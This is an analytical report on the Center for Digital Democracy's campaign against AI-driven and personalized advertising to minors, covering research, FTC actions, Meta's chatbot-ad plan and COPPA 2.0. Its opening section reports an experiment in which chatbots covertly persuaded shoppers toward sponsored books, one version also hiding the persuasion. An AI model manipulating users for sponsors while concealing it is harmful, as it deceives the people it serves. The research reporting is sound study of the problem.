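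CDD's claim about recognition has much stronger support. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a Kindle book using either a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so a shopper choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20 percent of the time. Afterward, they asked participants whether the system had favored any books, and which ones. Each participant's detection score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed nothing.

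| How the system promoted sponsored books | Participants who chose one | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine listed them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

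Persuasion in conversation had a very large effect, and the labels did not significantly reduce it. This supports the view Chester gave the FTC in 2022 that disclosure is a weak remedy. It also shifts the emphasis of CDD's argument, because Salvi and colleagues varied the chatbot's instructions but not how much it knew about each shopper. The experiment therefore shows the power of a biased adviser, not of a detailed profile. Walmart's paid suggestions in Sparky are closer to this design than the ads below ChatGPT's answers are.

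Disclosure may matter more for ordinary display ads. The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* reports this drop in clicks from a label that discloses who made the ad, not who paid for it.

For minors, Kopp relies on research about older forms of advertising. Most children don't understand until about age eight that ads are trying to sell them something, and they begin to understand tactics such as celebrity endorsement between 10 and 12. But Esther Rozendaal and colleagues argued in 2011 that children rarely apply this knowledge while watching, because entertaining ads prompt quick emotional reactions. Kopp also cites two studies of sponsored videos, from 2018 and 2019, as evidence that disclosures stop protecting young people who feel close to the influencer.

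Those studies predate AI personas, so applying them to chatbots is an inference, though a plausible one. In a 2025 survey that Kopp cites, 35 percent of children aged 9 to 17 said that chatting with an AI felt like talking to a friend. Most adults in the book experiment failed to notice the chatbot's bias, and there is little reason to expect a 13-year-old to do better.

### Whether the buyer loses

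The argument is weakest in claiming that sellers gain at the buyer's expense. Salvi and colleagues let participants trade their chosen book for a dollar. Between 30 and 39 percent kept the book, with no significant difference between the people a chatbot had persuaded and those who had used the search engine. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the trade again. The share who kept their book fell by about five points in the groups that had faced a persuasive chatbot, so most of those who had kept the book still wanted it.

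This result is less reassuring than it looks because the researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so those books were on average no worse than the others. A real advertiser may pay to promote something more expensive or less suitable. The experiment shows that a chatbot can change what shoppers choose, but not how much that would harm them in a real market.

Wu and Bao (2025), in *Advertising in AI systems*, a position paper, suggest a way to measure this cost. They propose that an AI answer containing an ad should satisfy

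U(with ad) ≥ α × U(without ad)

where U is the answer's usefulness and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much loss is acceptable. If α is 0.9, the ad may make the answer up to 10 percent less useful. CDD has published no comparison of this kind. Its case is strongest when the product itself can hurt the buyer, as with a diet plan for someone with an eating disorder, and much weaker for a pair of jeans.

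### Sales materials as evidence

The sales materials CDD relies on can be very good evidence of what companies intend. Unilever, for example, has described its AI-powered personalization as a way to trigger "non-conscious urges." The materials can also show what data a company uses.

The trade press sometimes supports CDD's reading. AdExchanger's *The Royal Rumble Is On For Who Wins Contextual Advertising* reported that some companies selling "contextual 2.0" relied on the kinds of user data that Kopp objected to. It added that the same companies might have called this fingerprinting five years earlier. Fingerprinting means identifying a device from its technical traits.

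Sales materials are much weaker evidence of effect, and the FTC's 2026 order against Cox Media Group shows how misleading a pitch can be. The company had promoted "AI listening" ads as a way to target people based on conversations their devices overheard, and anyone who believed this would have overestimated what the technology could do. CDD's argument does not depend on that pitch, but a critic who repeats such claims can make a product seem more powerful than it is.

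Kopp's 2023 article is especially vulnerable to this problem because it relies largely on vendors' descriptions of their own products. Her 2026 report draws on far more academic research, and she says she will flag central claims that rest on data from adults or on inference. But it still takes Seedtag's performance figures from the company's press releases.

### The industry's case and CDD's answer

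Publishers and platforms defend personalization as fundamental to the open web, and advertisers say it makes ads more relevant. But Zaino cites research by the consultancy Gartner in which almost half of customers found personalized messages irrelevant or intrusive.

The argument about cost is stronger. For the Indian experiment, the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy reports a rough estimate of $13 per video for 10,000 personalized AI videos, compared with about $120 each if a celebrity recorded them. The AI total includes $120,000 to hire the celebrity and build a digital copy, so the savings in this example favor companies with many customers.

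Small firms may gain more from AI that simply makes good ads. In a second experiment, Meguellati and colleagues showed 800 Americans one AI-generated phone ad beside one made by people, and 59.1 percent preferred the AI-generated ad. A computer scientist with no advertising training picked the AI ads, as a shop owner might. The experiment used only one pair of ads for each of four selling techniques, so the result may not hold for advertising in general. But NYU Stern's *Research Highlights* also reports that fully AI-generated ads raised click rates by up to 19 percent over ads made by human experts, and INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026) describes a similar finding.

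Kopp answers that these systems distort the market because companies compete on their ability to shape demand rather than on product quality. She also objects to treating "the normal turbulence of growing up" as commercial data, and calls for business models that do not depend on capturing attention. She does not estimate what small advertisers or users of free services would lose. Her answer is persuasive for children even without that estimate, since few people would defend an ad for being relevant to a 13-year-old's insecurities. To make the same case for adults buying dish soap, CDD would need evidence that tailored ads leave them worse off. Much of the saving also comes from making ads more cheaply, which companies could still do if they stopped using children's data to decide who sees which ad.

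## What CDD asked of the FTC and Congress, and what happened

CDD's most consistent request has been a ban on using children's and teenagers' data to choose their ads. Both houses of Congress have passed versions of this ban in different bills, but by early September 2026 they had not agreed on one text. CDD has had less success at the FTC, where a change of leadership in 2025 ended most of its hopes for new restrictions.

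### Enforcing existing law

The first of these requests came from the Transatlantic Consumer Dialogue, a coalition to which CDD belonged, rather than from CDD alone. The coalition's letter to President Biden of 20 June 2023, which CDD published, was about the dangers of generative AI in general. Biden signed his executive order on AI four months later, but the timing alone does not show that the letter influenced him.

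CDD made a more specific request on 7 October 2024, when Chester and Montgomery released their report on connected TV. It wrote to the chairs of the FTC and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the California attorney general and the California Privacy Protection Agency, asking them to act on the findings and regulate the industry. CDD had to write to several offices because no single US agency oversees the data a television collects. The FTC can pursue unfair or deceptive practices, the FCC mainly regulates broadcasters and cable companies, and California has a general privacy law. Both federal chairs left office in January 2025. CDD mentions no reply from any of the four in its later press releases.

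CDD set out its most detailed legal case a year later. On 1 October 2025, Meta announced that from 16 December it would use people's typed and spoken conversations with its AI chatbots to personalize ads and other content. Someone who chatted about hiking, for example, might see ads for boots. Meta said it would not use topics such as health, religion or politics to choose ads, but it offered no way to opt out. On 30 October, CDD and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) led a coalition that asked the FTC to stop the plan. EPIC's *Letter Calling for FTC Oversight and Suspension of Meta’s AI Chatbot Advertising* (2025), signed by 36 groups, rests on three legal arguments.

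The first argument comes from the FTC's 2020 order against Meta. Using private chats for advertising is clearly a new practice that needs a privacy review under the order. This is the most practical of the three arguments because the FTC can demand Meta's records of that review without first proving harm. But the order mostly governs how Meta makes decisions, so Meta may have complied if it reviewed the plan and documented its safeguards, even modest ones. The groups did not know whether Meta had done this, so they asked the FTC to say whether it had seen the review.

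They also argued that the plan was deceptive because people expect a private chat to stay out of advertising unless a company clearly tells them otherwise. Meta launched its AI assistants in September 2023. According to EPIC and its co-signers, Meta later disclosed that it used chats to train AI models but did not mention ads until October 2025. This argument is weaker because Meta announced the change eleven weeks in advance and told users fairly plainly by email, "We'll start using your interactions with AIs to personalize your experiences and ads." The case would be stronger if Meta had once promised to keep chats out of advertising, but the groups quoted no such promise.

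The unfairness argument is the least developed. Section 5 covers likely injuries as well as actual ones, which helped the groups because the plan had not started. They listed loss of privacy, chilled speech, discrimination and psychological harm, but did not estimate how common or severe these would be. Users could not opt out, though they could avoid the chatbot. The groups asserted that no benefit outweighed the harm without supporting the claim, and CDD's joint comments of 2022 had the same gap.

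The coalition asked the FTC to investigate, suspend the plan and publish its findings. It also wanted guidance stating that companies must get adults' opt-in consent before using their chats for advertising and may never use minors' chats this way. Meta went ahead on 16 December. In August 2026 CDD was still objecting to the lack of an opt-out, and it did not mention any FTC investigation of the practice in its statements.

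### New rules and a changed FTC

In 2022, CDD and its allies asked the FTC for a rule against data-driven advertising to minors. That rule depended on the agency's commercial surveillance proceeding. Such rules are slow to write because the FTC must first invite comments, then publish a proposed text, offer a hearing and show that the practice is widespread. Two Republican commissioners voted against opening the proceeding, and the FTC never published a proposed text under Chair Lina Khan. In September 2026, Chester was still urging the agency to "issue the necessary rules and policies."

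The FTC did finish a narrower rule in January 2025, days before Khan stepped down as chair, when it completed its first update of the COPPA children's privacy rule since 2013. Congress had given it a quicker procedure for rules under COPPA. Companies must now get separate parental consent before disclosing a child's data to third parties, and they cannot make access to a service depend on that consent. The update also limits how long they may keep the data. CDD and ten other groups had supported many of the proposals in 2024. Kopp called the result "a small but significant step" and credited the FTC. The rule does not protect teenagers, and its new consent requirement does not stop a platform from using its own data to choose ads.

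On 18 March 2025 President Trump removed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The commission had been split two to two since Khan left. Chester wrote the next day that the agency had become a "special interest lapdog." CDD and 24 other groups called the firings illegal and asked lawmakers to block Trump's FTC nominee until the two got their jobs back. In its *Warning* (2025), issued on 4 April, CDD cited unnamed sources in saying that people working under Elon Musk might be preparing mass firings at the agency.

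The removals deprived CDD of commissioners who could dissent publicly and press their colleagues to explain why they had not acted. Republicans would have gained a majority anyway once the Senate confirmed the nominee, Mark Meador. When the coalition wrote about Meta's chatbots in October, all three remaining commissioners were Republicans.

The change also affected CDD's quickest route to a ban at Meta, a 2023 FTC proposal to tighten the 2020 order so that Meta could not make money from minors' data. Meta responded by suing the FTC, claiming that the agency's structure was unconstitutional. CDD and other advocates described the suit as an attempt to shut the agency down. By October 2025 the FTC had put the proposal on hold.

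The FTC has still worked on AI and advertising, so "lapdog" is too strong. In September 2025 it opened an inquiry into companion chatbots, and in 2026 it issued the order against Cox Media Group over the false sales pitch for "AI listening" ads. But neither action restricts the targeting that CDD opposes.

CDD has also objected to how the new FTC protects children. In February 2026 the agency issued a policy statement encouraging companies to verify users' ages. CDD, EPIC and Fairplay replied in March that the statement lets general-audience websites collect personal information from everyone, including children, without parental consent, to find out who is a child. They asked for a formal rule with stricter limits on collecting and keeping that information. Kopp argued that companies such as Meta and Google already know which users are children and avoid acting on it. Kopp's claim may be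 true of the largest companies, but the operator of a small website without user accounts doesn't know which users are children.

### COPPA 2.0

Under a new law, the FTC would not have to prove that targeted advertising to teenagers is unfair. In February 2024 the Center for Digital Democracy welcomed a revised version of COPPA 2.0. Kopp said it would greatly reduce how much information online companies receive and make it easier for young people to delete their data. The top Democrat and Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee also supported the revision.

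The Senate passed COPPA 2.0 by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024 as part of a larger package that the House did not pass. The Senate passed the bill again in early March 2026, this time by unanimous consent. This means that no senator objected, though The Washington Times (2026) took it to mean that all 100 supported the bill. Engadget's *COPPA 2.0 passes the Senate again, unanimously this time* (2026) noted that Google had come to support the bill, although NetChoice, a trade group that includes Google, had opposed earlier versions.

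A House committee then postponed its own stand-alone version, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids’ internet safety bill* (2026). On 29 June the House passed a revised text as part of the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act, a package that also covers social media, chatbots and video games. The table compares the two versions, using EDUCAUSE's *House Passes Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act* and the law firm Pillsbury as sources for the House's age limits.

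| | Senate version | House version |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | March 2026, by unanimous consent | 29 June 2026, by 267 votes to 117 |
| Form | Stand-alone bill | Part of the KIDS Act |
| Ages covered | Under 17 | Children under 14 and teenagers from 14 through 17 |
| Targeted ads to minors | Banned | Banned |
| When a company is treated as knowing a user's age | It knows, or the circumstances fairly imply that it knows | It knows or should have known |
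| Stronger state laws | Allowed | Allowed unless they conflict with the federal law |

The wording on knowledge matters because companies often say they did not realize a user was a minor. Suppose a 15-year-old signs up with a false birth date but posts photos of her first day of tenth grade. If the law required actual knowledge, the company could say it never noticed. Under the House's "should have known" test, a regulator could argue that a reasonably careful company would have noticed. The House had earlier considered a weaker test for large platforms, willful disregard. Under such a test, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026), courts would probably require evidence that a company believed the user was likely a minor and deliberately avoided finding out.

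Critics reply that a stricter test will lead websites to check everyone's age. R Street Institute's *The KIDS Act Is Not All Right* (2026), from a free-market think tank, quotes the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, asking how a site can avoid collecting data on users of certain ages without learning how old they are. In Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026), the foundation's Joe Mullin predicted that services would turn to driver's licenses, passports and facial scans. CDD shares some of this concern, as its March letter shows. A site could avoid age checks by ending targeted ads for all users, but it would lose revenue from adults.

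NetChoice objects on free-speech grounds. Its director of government affairs said in a statement, quoted in Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026), that the revised House package still treats legal speech as inherently harmful. This objection is a more serious problem for rules about what young people may read than for an advertising ban because, as the Congressional Research Service explains, courts usually apply a less demanding test, intermediate scrutiny, to laws that restrict only commercial speech.

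The advertising ban is a smaller obstacle to an agreement between the House and Senate than the Kids Online Safety Act, another part of the KIDS Act. Children and Screens (2026), a research nonprofit that signed the letter about Meta, describes the two chambers' versions of COPPA 2.0 as largely aligned. The Senate sponsors of the Kids Online Safety Act want to legally require platforms to prevent harms such as eating disorders and compulsive use, while the House bill requires only "reasonable policies" against a shorter list of harms. By putting COPPA 2.0 in the same package, the House tied the advertising ban to this dispute.

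After the House vote, a Senate committee advanced four child-safety bills of its own, setting up a clash between the chambers, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. On 1 September, a House subcommittee advanced another bill, on parental consent for social media, according to Roll Call's *Panel punts kids’ social media ban for data consent mandate* (2026).

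If the House version of COPPA 2.0 becomes law, state attorneys general could sue on behalf of their residents and ask for damages, so CDD would not have to rely on the FTC alone.

### Limits on what AI systems may do

COPPA 2.0's ban on "individual-specific" ads leaves contextual ones alone, and a chatbot that recommends a sponsored concealer because a girl has just mentioned her acne could arguably fall into either category. Kopp's 2026 report therefore asks lawmakers to regulate what the systems do as well as what data companies hold, since a system can sort someone into a cohort without keeping any record of her. The report proposes four principles, addressed first to California:

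1. Companies should disclose what their systems are built to maximize.
2. The law should ban advertising to children in AI products, or at least personalized advertising. It should also ban optimizing for "persuadability," inferring emotions for commercial purposes, and feeding the measured results of ads back into targeting.
3. A company's obligations should depend on what its system does to minors as a group, whatever the company knew about any one of them.
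4. Companies should keep targeting data out of AI chats and keep data from those chats out of advertising. They should submit to independent audits, and obtaining a user's consent should not exempt them.

"Persuadability" is the hardest of these terms to turn into law. It could mean the difference an ad makes to a person's behavior:

persuadability = P(buys if shown the ad) − P(buys if not shown it)

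One teenager might have a 60 percent chance of buying a pair of sneakers with the ad and a 58 percent chance without it, while another has a 10 percent chance with it and a 4 percent chance without it. A system that targets likely buyers will choose the first teenager, while one that targets persuadable people will choose the second, because the ad raises the second teenager's chance by six points and the first's by only two. A ban based on this definition would cover systems that target the largest difference but not those that only predict clicks or purchases. Extending the ban to those would outlaw most automated advertising to minors, including many contextual ads. CDD might welcome that, but banning the ads directly would be simpler.

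A ban on inferring emotions also needs careful limits, because a chatbot may have to recognize distress to direct a teenager to help. The words "for commercial purposes" are meant to allow this. An auditor would have to check that the same inference did not influence a product recommendation.

The third principle is a response to companies that claim not to know users' ages. In August 2026, Kopp suggested that a company whose system reaches a disproportionate number of minors should have to show that it is not using banned practices on them. Someone must still estimate how many users are minors, but an outside researcher could do that with a survey or a volunteer panel, which would be less intrusive than checking everyone's identity.

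Under the free-speech tests the Congressional Research Service describes, a ban limited to personalized ads for minors would probably be easier to defend than a ban on all advertising to them, because companies could still promote a lawful product in other ways. Courts are even more lenient when the government requires a company to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its products. A statement that a system ranks ads by expected sales might qualify, but a company would surely contest a requirement to say that its system exploits children.

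CDD's demand for disclosure seems at odds with its comments to the FTC a month later. The FTC had proposed a policy on surveillance pricing, the use of data about shoppers to set the prices they pay, with disclosure as a remedy. Chester replied that decades of research show that "disclosure doesn't work" and told the agency to withdraw the policy and bring cases under Section 5. The positions are compatible if the disclosures are for different audiences. A label leaves hurried shoppers to protect themselves, whereas Kopp wants regulators and researchers to see how the systems work, and she treats disclosure as a minimum. But Chester rejected disclosure without making that distinction. Most of his examples, such as Dollar General's offer to reach 100 million shoppers, also concern targeted advertising rather than pricing, though Kroger's personalized coupons do change what people pay.

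When CDD released the report in August 2026, Senator Edward Markey, the lead sponsor of COPPA 2.0, praised it and called for "strong rules of the road" but did not endorse the four principles. CDD said states had passed more than a hundred AI laws, none of them aimed at AI-driven advertising.

Later that month, state attorneys general won a large settlement from Meta without such a law. Meta agreed to pay about $17 billion over ten years, block minors from using Instagram overnight, and remove "like" counts from their accounts. Kopp welcomed the changes but objected that they left Meta's advertising business intact. She estimated that each year's payment would equal about ten days of Meta's profit.
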